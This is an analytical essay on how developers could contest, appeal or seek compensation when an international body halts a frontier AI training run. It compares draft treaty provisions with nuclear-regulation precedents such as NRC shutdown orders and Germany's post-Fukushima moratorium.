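# Compensation, liability and appeal when an international body halts a frontier AI training run

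## Halt orders and what the draft treaties say about contesting them

A halt order is a binding instruction to stop a training run, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. Many thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers regularly save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume the run from one after a power failure, a hardware fault or an order to stop. A halt therefore does not normally destroy a model. The developer loses the computation done since the last checkpoint, which is usually little, but the delay may be long.

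As of October 2026, no international body can order a halt to an AI training run. National governments can act against AI models within their reach, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic's models, but international powers exist only as proposals. Finke (2026) still describes them that way in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how limits on AI training might end. Several of these proposals would let an international body halt a run, but they offer little to a developer who thinks the order is wrong, and the two most detailed drafts have no clause on payment for a wrongful halt.

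### The pause clause and the clocks around it

The fuller of the two multilateral texts is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They say the text is illustrative and that they are not well versed in international law, which may explain some of the gaps. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states. Its Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states, and a Director-General would run the technical staff.

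Article IV of the draft sorts training runs by total compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and hand over the training code, and the agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, unless two-thirds of the Executive Council votes for an exception.

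The draft sets out the power to halt in one sentence. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause of a run, or of a whole class of runs, until it deems it safe to proceed. The draft does not define "worrisome" or assign the decision to the Director-General or the Council. It also does not require the agency to give reasons or hear the developer first. Because a pause can cover a class of runs, the agency can stop a developer whose own run showed nothing unusual because of what monitors saw in a competitor's.

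A pause order also has no end date and lasts until the agency is satisfied. By contrast, Article III lets the Director-General change the FLOP thresholds at once when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Finke, who writes about relaxing treaty-wide limits rather than single orders, explains why a condition for lifting restrictions is hard to write well. A condition that tracks the real danger is difficult to verify, and one that everybody can verify tends to miss part of the danger. Developers would also aim to meet the letter of the condition, while their opponents would try to keep the limit in place after the danger has gone.

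Under this draft, a run can also be stopped without the pause clause. Lowering the threshold can turn a lawful run into a banned one overnight. Article VII requires operators to power off their hardware wherever the agency decides that its verification methods cannot give enough assurance, which may not be the operator's fault. A state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and can let it resume only with the agency's approval. The developer's loss is the same in each case, so a rule on appeal or compensation that covered only pause orders would leave large gaps.

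*Article IV* does provide one appeal, against delays in approving a planned run. If the agency has not responded within thirty days of a state reporting the run, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. Only states can then appeal against "excessive delays", and they must do so to the agency's own Director or Executive Council. They have no equivalent appeal against a pause they think has gone on too long.

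### What changed in the November 2025 agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rework much the same text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The wording of the pause order is almost unchanged, but a Coalition Technical Body replaces the agency, and the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China.

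Before any run above 10²² FLOP starts, inspectors representing the two countries must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. Silence no longer counts as approval, and the thirty-day period and the appeal against delay are gone.

The text also contains a remedy that its drafters may not have thought of as one. Under Article III each member of the Council can veto decisions of the technical body, and nothing in that article exempts pause orders. On a plain reading, Washington could veto a halt on an American developer, and Beijing could do the same for a Chinese one. A veto would be fast and would involve no evidence or hearing. It would be of little use to a developer in France or the Emirates, which would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to act on its behalf. If the two leading AI powers can each release their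 own companies, the halt order is also weakest against the developers for whom the drafters designed it.

### Article XI: disputes between states

Both drafts set out a dispute procedure in nearly identical words. A state with a concern about how the agreement is working, including possible non-compliance by another state, notifies that state and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If this does not resolve the concern, the first state can ask the Council to help adjudicate.

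Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, but shortened the period because AI moves quickly. They say they hope states will wait for a ruling before resorting to "protective actions", the drafts' term for measures ranging from sabotage to military strikes on data centres. But the 36-hour and 5-day limits apply only to the state that must answer, and the Council has no deadline for its ruling.

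A host state (the state where the run takes place, which must enforce the order) could perhaps use Article XI to contest a halt order. The article's opening words cover concerns about "the implementation" of the agreement, which is broad enough to include such an order. The rest of the article is poorly suited to this use. It assumes that the dispute is with another state, so its deadlines for a reply would not bind the body that issued the order. The Council would be judging an order from an organisation that it oversees, and in the November 2025 version it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding. The listed outcomes are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and a recommendation of protective actions. These all apply to a state that has broken the agreement, and none of them lifts a halt or compensates for a loss. The commentary mentions the International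 Court of Justice when it describes the chemical weapons model, but Article XI names no court.

Neither draft gives the developer a role in the procedure or a right to be heard, to appeal or to bring a claim, and neither has an article on compensation for a halted run. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues discuss compensation in two other contexts. They note that the United States could use its power to take private property, if it pays for it, when forcing the concentration of chips in monitored facilities, and they raise the idea of paying whistleblowers. They concede that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" but propose no scheme for sharing those costs.

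This silence on compensation should not be read as a refusal. If a treaty neither grants nor excludes compensation, the developer can still seek whatever national law, investment treaties and general international law provide.

### Other proposals

The nearest thing to a court in these texts is the "adjudicator" proposed in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The paper proposes a broad convention with a separate protocol on safety, and the adjudicator would be one of the protocol's institutions. It would decide disputes between states and take cases in jurisdictions that lack adequate law of their own, for instance on liability. This second role is the only provision in any of the texts that might conceivably let a private company bring a case,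 although the paper does not specify who could file one. The adjudicator would submit its findings, including proposed remedies, to a political council as recommendations. The same council would decide on enforcement, so a developer that won its case might still get no remedy.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues supply a standard for contesting a halt order, which the two superintelligence drafts lack. Restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and otherwise do as little harm as possible to innovation, prosperity and other goals. A reviewing body could test an order against that standard, which it could hardly do with a term like "worrisome".

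*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give the power to pause development to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Developers could train above a compute threshold under strict oversight, and the network could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The proposals surveyed in the paper set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so whether a given run is unrestricted, supervised or forbidden depends heavily on which draft states adopt.

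*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", which includes hardware that shuts down large clusters remotely or automatically once they pass a limit. Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft lists a similar remote switch, which the Council could use to disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. When a halt order depends on the host state's police and regulators, a national court can at least tell them to wait, but its ruling will not turn the chips back on if the international body has switched them off itself.

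### Who loses money

The developer is the obvious loser, but a halt spreads further than that.

- The developer goes on paying for chips and staff while the run stands still, and its model reaches the market later than it would have done.
- The owner of the chips is often a cloud company. It loses rent if the contract lets the developer stop paying, and it may struggle to find another tenant, because an order against a class of runs removes the likeliest ones.
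- Other cloud customers lose service when an order reaches a whole facility, as the power-off rule in Article VII would, even if their own work has nothing to do with the danger.
- Investors see their shares fall, and lenders who financed the chips may find that the rental income behind the loan has stopped.
- Staff may lose their jobs, or the value of pay that they took in shares. Scher and colleagues expect some researchers to end up unemployed under their agreement.
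- The host state loses tax revenue and perhaps a strategic lead. It also bears the cost of enforcement, and because its officials carry out the order, it is a natural target for everyone else's claims.

These losses overlap, so adding up every claimant's figure would count some of the money twice. For example, the developer bears the cost of renting the chips for as long as it keeps paying, and the chip owner loses money only if those payments stop.

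### Justified, mistaken and unlawful halts

The case for compensation depends a good deal on whether the halt was justified, mistaken or unlawful. A halt is justified if the danger was real. It is mistaken if the danger was not real but the order was lawful on the evidence then available. It is unlawful if the order broke the rules that govern the agency, for example if the agency tried to pause a run below 10²² FLOP, which *Article IV* exempts from its oversight. An order can be unlawful even if the danger was real, because the wrong official signed it or the agency skipped a required step.

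A justified halt and a mistaken one look the same on the day of the order, and may for a long time afterwards, because nobody can see what the stopped run would have produced. The available tests cannot reliably distinguish them either. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute's statement that such evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An agency that relies on these tests will stop some harmless runs and let some dangerous ones continue.

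Under some proposals, regulators would knowingly accept the risk of mistaken halts. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for example, would have them use the most conservative reasonable risk estimate where the science is uncertain. That may well be the right policy when the feared outcome is a global catastrophe, but it makes mistaken halts foreseeable. The case for making the halted developer bear the loss is therefore weaker than it would be for a freak accident.

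The wording of the pause clause also makes it hard to show that an order was unlawful, because an unlawful order must break a rule and the two superintelligence drafts contain very few. The clause does not define what triggers a pause or require any procedure, so an order that would be unlawful under a stricter treaty would be at worst mistaken under these drafts. A treaty that kept this clause but compensated only for unlawful halts would hardly ever pay compensation.

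### An illustrative run

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $3 per chip per hour. That is $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day. A five-day wait for clarification of the kind in Article XI would cost $36 million in chip time, and thirty days would cost $216 million. These figures exclude all other costs, such as staff and lost sales.

The run is invented, and the $3 hourly rate is an assumption. The chips' purchase price gives a rough check on it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the cost of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Renting out a chip around the clock at $3 an hour would recover that in about fourteen months, not counting electricity, buildings and idle time. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, so the rate is at least plausible. Newer chips may rent for quite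 different amounts, and the daily cost would change in proportion, to $4.8 million at $2 an hour or $12 million at $5.

This run would be illegal almost from the start under the two superintelligence drafts. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most those drafts allow without an exception. That is about 280,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 such chips would get through in less than three hours. At the assumed rate, it comes to only about $840,000 of chip time, so pausing a run within the limit would be a minor loss for a large company. The expensive cases under those drafts are runs already in progress when the ban takes effect, and large runs that the body first permits as exceptions and later stops. Expensive halts would be more common under a proposal like that of Scholefield and colleagues, since developers could keep training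 at full scale until the network told them to pause. The illustration assumes such a regime.

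## How nuclear regulators stop work and how operators contest it

Nuclear law has a written procedure for stopping work at once and contesting the order afterwards, which the draft AI treaties lack. In the United States, section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out this procedure for orders from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civil reactors. The NRC has used its power to stop both running reactors and partly built ones. Germany and South Korea stopped nuclear work with much less procedure, and in Germany the operators went to court over their losses.

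### The order and the motion against it

The current rule is *Orders* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. An order must allege violations, or describe "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify it, and specify the proposed action. It must also list the issues for a hearing and give its effective date. The operator normally has twenty days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and can demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may harm can request a hearing within the same period.

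Operators can usually contest an order before it takes effect. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. It must give its reasons for doing so. It has had this power since 1962, according to its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), which explains the last major revision of the procedure.

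An operator facing an immediate order can file a motion to set aside its immediate effect, with its answer or sooner. The operator must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence, and must attach affidavits or other proof. NRC staff have five days to reply. The presiding officer, who hears the case within the agency, can call witnesses, but the parties get no subpoenas and no discovery (the compulsory exchange of documents), so the operator has to make its case largely from its own records. The officer must rule "expeditiously", which the NRC takes to mean generally within fifteen days.

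The staff can meet the adequate evidence test fairly easily. In a 2005 case about the company Safety Light, an NRC licensing board defined adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence". Preponderant evidence makes a claim more likely than not, so the staff can win with less. They must support both the violation and the need for immediate action, or else show that the violation was wilful.

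The operator has to start the challenge and produce evidence, but the NRC staff have to persuade the presiding officer. The NRC wrote this division into the rule in 2015, after one of its judges pointed out that the old wording could be read as requiring the operator to disprove the charge.

Even a successful motion does not by itself restart the plant. The presiding officer cannot stay the order, meaning suspend it while the challenge is pending. A ruling that upholds the order's immediate effect is the agency's final decision on that point. A ruling against immediate effect goes to the Commission, and the order stays in effect until the Commission acts. If the fifteen days for a ruling run from the motion, the ruling comes about two weeks after the order for an operator that files the same day, and about five weeks after it for one that takes the full twenty days to file. At $7.2 million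 a day in chip time, those waits would cost the invented training run $108 million and $252 million.

An operator can also consent to the order, but it then gives up its hearing and any later challenge in court, even on points where it might have won. Consenting may still be better for a company that mainly wants to restart.

### Five reactors, March 1979

The closest American precedent for a halt on a whole class of runs began with a software error. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, calculated earthquake stresses in reactor pipes with a program that added loads algebraically, so loads in opposite directions cancelled and the program could understate the stress. The firm noticed an odd result at Beaver Valley, a reactor in Pennsylvania, in October 1978. In December the operator told the NRC that only one safety pipe needed changes. An NRC inspector kept asking questions, and the cause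 emerged at a meeting on 8 March 1979. The operator stopped the reactor the next day, while NRC staff went to Stone & Webster's offices to check other designs.

On 13 March the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down or stay shut. Denton (1979), the head of its reactor office, signed the orders for the two at Surry in Virginia. He reasoned that an earthquake might damage so much piping that the backup safety systems would fail together. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, and Surry 2 was already down for repairs. Under the orders, the operator could restart the reactors only after it had recalculated the stresses in all affected safety systems with a sound computer program and fixed whatever fell short of the engineering code.

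Stone & Webster's representatives told Congress that milder measures would have been safe. The Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, rejected three of them in a letter to a congressional committee (NRC, 1979). He wrote that running at lower power would not reduce the stress in the pipes, that an earthquake watch was impractical because nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and that extra staff would do little to help a plant withstand one. A panel reviewing an AI halt order would want to see similar reasoning, with each lesser measure tested against the specific danger.

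Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, told the Commission that neither NRC staff nor the operators were weighing the danger against the cost of the halt, partly because nobody could predict what a severe earthquake would do to the plants. The agency's lawyers thought it had no authority to consider broad economic effects, such as the extra oil imports, but that it could reject further safety measures because of their cost once a plant met the minimum standard.

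According to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, Denton had testified that the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year at each site. Over a five-month halt, that comes to between one in 2,400 and one in 24,000. The agency's later estimates for Maine Yankee were higher on one measure of ground motion, at roughly one such earthquake every 50 to 700 years.

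The same document gives the dates on which the orders ended and the daily cost of replacement electricity, minus the cost of the nuclear fuel saved. Multiplying the number of days each order lasted by this daily cost gives a rough total for each reactor in 1979 dollars.

| Reactor | Order ended | Days from 13 March | Net replacement power per day | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 24 May | 72 | $450,000 | $32 million |
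| FitzPatrick | 14 August | 154 | $330,000 | $51 million |
| Surry 1 | 22 August | 162 | $340,000 | $55 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | August | 141 to 171 | $160,000 | $23–27 million |

Together these come to a little over $160 million, not counting repairs and engineering work. Beaver Valley's daily figure is low because its owners replaced the lost output mostly with coal instead of oil. The NRC made no estimate for Surry 2, since the reactor would have been idle anyway.

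Reanalysis at Maine Yankee found that the piping needed no changes. The NRC had at first thought that the error affected the plant extensively, but it affected only nineteen pipe lines. The order looks lawful on the evidence available in March, but it was mistaken because the feared defect was not there. Beaver Valley needed three new shock absorbers, at least one reinforced pipe connection and changes to six pipe supports. That halt was justified, at least in the sense that the plant did not meet its safety standard. The NRC issued both orders on the same day over the same error. A halt on a whole class of training runs could easily produce the same mixture of justified and mistaken halts, so a compensation scheme would have to judge each run separately.

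FitzPatrick's owner, the Power Authority of the State of New York, did contest its order, asking the Commission on 30 March to rescind it immediately. It argued that the region was seismically quiet and that the shutdown itself did harm. The order stayed in force until August. The request perhaps had little chance, because the owner was not doing the technical work that would have supported its claim about earthquakes, and by then it had completed only 14 of some 95 computer analyses.

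The length of the shutdown depended on how quickly the reanalysis could be done. Stone & Webster had more than 200 computer runs to redo in Boston, and Kenneke saw little that the Commission could do to speed up the work. At best, he expected Maine Yankee to restart at the end of April and the others by early June. He also noticed that operators preferred further calculation to simple repairs that would have strengthened the plants. They apparently feared that new hardware would count as a plant modification and require a hearing before restart, prolonging the shutdown.

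### Zimmer and Peach Bottom

Two later orders turned on the quality of management, and each kept a plant idle for more than a year.

The NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio on 12 November 1982, after investigations into the quality of the work. The halt covered even the repair of faulty construction, according to the terms reproduced in the NRC's *Staff Evaluation of the Proposed Course of Action*. To resume, the lead owner, Cincinnati Gas & Electric, had to obtain an independent review of its management, among other steps.

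While the order stood, the engineering company Bechtel put the plant's cost at $3.1 billion, against an original estimate of $1.7 billion, according to the trade article *Zimmer cancellation looms; CG and E mulls its options*. The owners disagreed over who should pay, and Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* reports that two of them asked an Ohio court to decide who would be liable for $1.6 billion if the project collapsed. On 21 January 1984, fourteen months after the order, the owners gave up on nuclear power at the site and announced that they would try to convert the plant to coal, as Cincinnati Gas & Electric's *Motion for Withdrawal of Application* records. The halt was not the only cause of the loss, since the poor construction would have been expensive to fix anyway.

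On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a tip that control-room operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later, it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours, according to an NRC notice to other plants; Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The agency could issue this order without finding faulty equipment, on the ground that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely (NRC 1988).

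The plant stayed shut for about two years. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1989 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. In practice the NRC approved a corrective plan, carried out several inspections, held public meetings and then voted on the restart. The halt cost the operator, Philadelphia Electric, about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

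Section 2.202 does not provide for paying an operator whose plant stood idle under a mistaken order. The utility first pays for staff, repairs and replacement electricity itself. It then asks the state commission that regulates its prices to let it recover the money from customers, and the commission can refuse any part that it blames on bad management. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission took up that question for Peach Bottom less than five months after the shutdown. Its papers from a 1989 case list the disallowance of the cost of 14.3 days of replacement power at Unit 2 because of imprudent management. In the United States, customers and shareholders therefore share the loss, and the NRC pays nothing. A company can still try suing the government for taking its property, as Allied-General Nuclear Services did over a fuel reprocessing plant.

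### The German moratorium

After the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011, Germany's federal government and the states with reactors agreed to take the seven oldest offline for three months. The states had to issue the orders because they supervise reactors on the federation's behalf. The federal environment ministry gave them a legal basis, section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervisor stop a plant that breaches its licence or may pose a radiation danger. On 18 March the state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to shut Biblis A and to keep Biblis B, which was down for maintenance, from restarting.

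RWE sued in Hesse's higher administrative court on 1 April. Two other utilities, E.ON and EnBW, obeyed their orders and did not sue. Under German law, filing such a suit normally suspends the order automatically (suspensory effect), unless the authority has declared the order immediately enforceable. Hesse had not, so RWE could legally have restarted Biblis A, but it left the reactor off. In August 2011 a new phase-out law permanently shut down all seven reactors and an eighth that was already offline.

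The court ruled in February 2013 that the Biblis order was unlawful because Hesse had not heard RWE before issuing it, had not shown that the statutory conditions were met, and had not properly exercised its discretion. The Federal Administrative Court refused leave to appeal that December. Hesse could easily have given RWE a hearing. Even in the rush of March 1979, the NRC telephoned Surry's operator twice to explain the problem before issuing its order.

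The three utilities then sued for damages in the civil courts. RWE claimed about €235 million, E.ON about €380 million and EnBW about €260 million. German law makes the state liable when officials breach their duties, but section 839(3) of the Civil Code bars the claim if the injured party deliberately or negligently failed to use a legal remedy to avert the loss. The regional court in Bonn dismissed EnBW's claim on this ground in April 2016, and the court in Hanover dismissed E.ON's in July. A timely suit would have suspended the orders, so the companies could have kept their reactors running. RWE's case, in Essen, appears to have ended without a ruling on damages, which leaves open whether an operator has done enough to avoid the bar if it sues but does not use the resulting suspension.

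A good argument for the rule is that it stops a company from leaving an order it believes is unlawful unchallenged and then claiming damages from the state years later. It also gives the authority a chance to correct its mistake before losses grow. But the rule is hard for a company to follow in a crisis. Restarting an old reactor against the government's wishes, weeks after Fukushima, would have been commercially and politically reckless. EnBW was in an especially odd position because the state that ordered its reactors shut also owned nearly half of its shares.

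The German bar on damages also depends on a remedy that can prevent the loss. Under the American procedure, the order stays in force during a challenge, so even a prompt motion prevents little of an operator's loss in the first weeks. A treaty that combined the German bar with the American refusal of a stay would make developers appeal just to preserve a damages claim, even though the appeal could not restart their runs. The bar would make no sense under the two superintelligence drafts, because they give developers no appeal.

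### What the Constitutional Court required Germany to pay for

In a separate dispute, E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall challenged the phase-out law in the Federal Constitutional Court. In December 2016 the court upheld most of the law. It held that the early closures were limits on the use of property, which the legislature can normally impose without compensation. It ruled that they were not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors for itself.

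The court nevertheless found two gaps. A 2002 law had given each reactor a fixed quantity of electricity it could still produce, and the new closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use all of theirs. Parliament had to provide some adjustment for this, and also had to address investments that operators had made in reliance on an extension of reactor lifetimes in late 2010, a few months before the government reversed course. The court required no payment for the extra production that the extension would have allowed. Parliament's first attempt at compensation failed, and a 2021 settlement ended the dispute, along with Vattenfall's separate investment claim.

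For AI, it is useful to distinguish between what a company expected to earn and what it spent because the state invited it to. On this reasoning, a developer could not claim the profits of a model that a treaty body later refused to let it train. It would have a better case for recovering money it spent on computation after the body approved the run, at least if the body withdrew its approval for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct.

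### Shin-Kori 5 and 6

South Korea's pause in 2017 was shorter and involved no finding of danger. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against new reactors, and two at Shin-Kori were just under 30 per cent complete. In June his government proposed stopping work while a citizens' panel considered whether to finish them. The board of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned company building the reactors, decided in July to stop. In October 59.5 per cent of the 471 panel members voted to continue, and work resumed within days.

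The company estimated that the three-month pause would cost about 100 billion won, then roughly $90 million. It bore that cost, including compensation for its contractors, and the public ultimately owned most of the company. The arrangement was quick partly because the government controlled the company. A private AI developer might also agree to pause at a regulator's request, and many would prefer that to a public fight. The developer should settle who pays before it agrees, because once it has stopped voluntarily, it may have no order to challenge and no official act on which to base a claim.

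### How far the comparison holds

In 1979 the NRC faced much the same choice that a body supervising training runs would face. It had reason to suspect a serious defect but could not tell how many plants shared it, and finding out would take weeks. The halt left the plants intact but their owners lost time, much as a developer can keep a half-trained model at a checkpoint but falls behind while the run is stopped. In both settings the operator or developer holds most of the evidence and has to do much of the checking.

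One difference is that a reactor operator accepts a detailed licence and engineering codes before it starts, so both sides can check an order against them. Denton could cite the earthquake design rule that Surry might be violating. The treaty drafts also require approval for larger runs, but a panel would have little to check a later halt against if the approval contained no written safety conditions.

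A bigger problem is that there is no equivalent of a pipe-stress calculation to establish that a half-trained model is safe. Engineers disagreed about earthquakes by a factor of ten or more, but they knew how to calculate stress in a pipe, and once they reran the calculations with a sound program, they could say which plants met the code. An order based on an alarming test result might therefore resemble Peach Bottom more than Maine Yankee, because the agency would have lost confidence and there would be no agreed way to restore it. Maine Yankee was free to restart after 72 days, while Peach Bottom waited about two years. The two cases differ in other ways, but a developer would have good reason to want the order to state the conditions for resuming.

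A regulated utility can ask its commission to let it charge customers for the cost of a prudent shutdown, and most of those customers have no other supplier. An AI developer has no such commission, and its customers can move to a competitor whose run was not halted. Replacement electricity also has a market price, so the NRC could estimate the daily cost of each halt within weeks. A developer can show what it pays for idle chips just as easily, but the value of reaching the market three months earlier is much harder to prove.

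## Who could appeal, and to which panel or court

A developer's right to appeal depends first on whom the halt order binds. International bodies mostly give orders to states, which use their own laws to make companies comply. If halt orders work this way, only the host state can contest the order itself. The developer can at best challenge its government's enforcement in a national court. A treaty could instead bind the developer directly, for example through the approval it needs before starting a run. The developer would then need a panel or court that accepts cases from private companies, and few international courts do.

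### Orders to the state and orders to the developer

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues imposes its duties on states. The pause clause does not specify who must comply, but it presumably binds the host state. Under Article VIII, the division that defines restricted research answers questions from researchers and organisations about what is restricted, and it can propose new definitions at their request. A laboratory could therefore ask the division to narrow a research ban, but a developer with an idle cluster has no comparable right.

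When only states can file, the developer needs a government to take up its case. This is called diplomatic protection, and the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that the state alone decides whether to provide it. The case concerned a Canadian company that operated in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders. The court held that Belgium could not sue for the shareholders because the claim belonged to the state where the company was incorporated. If an American company trains a model in the Emirates, the Emirates could contest the order as host state and the United States could claim on the company's behalf, but neither has to. The court could not hear a claim against the international body itself, because only states can be parties to its cases.

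If only states could appeal, a developer whose government supports the halt would have no international remedy, even if the order were plainly unlawful. That government might have voted for the order, or might prefer a domestic competitor. A direct right of appeal would give the developer standing, but the developer would still depend on the government for permits, electricity and perhaps contracts, and might hesitate to sue. A developer whose government opposes the halt may do better under a states-only rule, since a state can bargain with other states in ways that a company cannot.

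A treaty also has to decide whether others who lose money from a halt can appeal. The American nuclear procedure lets anyone whom an order may harm request a hearing. If only the addressee of a halt order can appeal, the cloud company that owns the chips must rely on its tenant to do so, and the tenant may have little reason to appeal if its contract lets it stop paying rent.

### The body's own council

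The simplest forum is the council of states that already governs the body. It needs no new judges, can meet within days, and can lift an order without finding a legal error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers this remedy in its model inspection agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under paragraph 21, a state can ask the agency's Board of Governors to consider any question about the agreement, and the Board must invite the state to the discussion, so a state without a seat on the Board can still take part.

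Scher and colleagues' draft has less generous terms. Its Executive Council may hold sessions with states that are not members and share sensitive information with them, but it chooses which ones to invite. If France asked to speak for a French developer, the Council could refuse.

A council is a poor judge of an appeal when its members' own companies compete with the halted developer. Those members gain from every extra week of delay. They may also learn from the appeal itself, because the developer would find it hard to show that its run is safe without producing test results and perhaps code. Under the draft, the technical body already shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. A treaty could require members with competing developers to stand aside, but in a council made up of those two countries, that would leave nobody to decide the appeal.

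The effect of a council deadlock depends on whether a halt order stays in force by default. If the order stands until the council lifts it, one member with a veto who is hostile to the developer can keep the run stopped. If the order lapses unless the council confirms it, one friendly member with a veto can end the order. The veto that the United States and China hold over the draft's technical body works much like the second rule.

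The United Nations has partly solved this problem for people and companies on its Al-Qaida sanctions list, who can petition an independent Ombudsperson without help from any government. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the listing ends after sixty days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A similar rule for halt orders would let a developer appeal on its own, and a rival state would have to persuade the other members to prolong the halt. The referral is the weak point because it returns the decision to the great powers.

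### A technical review panel

A review panel would consist of experts independent of the officials who issued the order. States might be more willing to let developers appeal to the panel than to a court, because a finding about a test result does not judge any state's conduct. The panel could confirm, lift or change the order, for example by letting training continue without a particular set of data. Its most useful power might be to specify which further tests would settle the matter.

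None of the draft treaties provides for such a panel. Scher and colleagues' technical body has divisions for technical reviews and for legal compliance, but the Director-General can create and disband divisions, so neither would be independent. The safety protocol proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues separates the work more clearly, with a scientific commission to assess how risky different types of model are and an agency to set standards and monitor compliance. The commission's experts would be independent of the agency, but they would also have supplied the risk assessment the agency relied on, so in an appeal they would often be reviewing their own advice.

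Finding panel members would be hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Most people who can interpret a partly trained frontier model have probably worked for the appellant or one of its competitors. Academics and government testers could fill some seats, but they would have less experience with runs of this size.

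Engineers are also badly placed to decide whether the right official signed the order or whether a threshold applied. American nuclear licensing boards deal with this by combining one member qualified to run legal proceedings with two who have technical or other relevant expertise, and an AI panel could do the same. Its rulings would also have to be binding, unlike those of the adjudicator Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

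### Arbitration, and what the IAEA keeps out of it

In arbitration, each side usually appoints one arbitrator and the two choose a third, so a hostile council cannot pick the judges. The tribunal has power only if both sides agreed to it, in the treaty or in a contract. The written approval for a developer's run could include an arbitration clause, but the body could refuse to include one. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has published rules for this kind of case, the *Optional Rules for Arbitration Between International Organizations and Private Parties 1996* (1996). They cover interim measures, experts appointed by the tribunal, and parties that fail to appear.

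The IAEA's model agreement provides for arbitration, but not where it matters most. The parties are the state and the agency, so the company that runs a reactor has no right to file. Under paragraph 20, the two sides must consult if either asks. Paragraph 22 then allows either to take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both. If one side does not appoint its arbitrator within thirty days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do it. A further thirty days are allowed for choosing the chairman. A reluctant party could therefore delay the hearing by sixty days, which would cost the invented training run $432 million in chip time.

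Paragraph 22 excludes disputes about a finding under paragraph 19 and about any action that follows from it. Such a finding means that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, and the Board does not have to prove that any was diverted. The power-off rule in Article VII of the AI drafts sets a similar test. After a finding, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council and suspend assistance. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance, but the state makes its case to the same Board that makes the finding.

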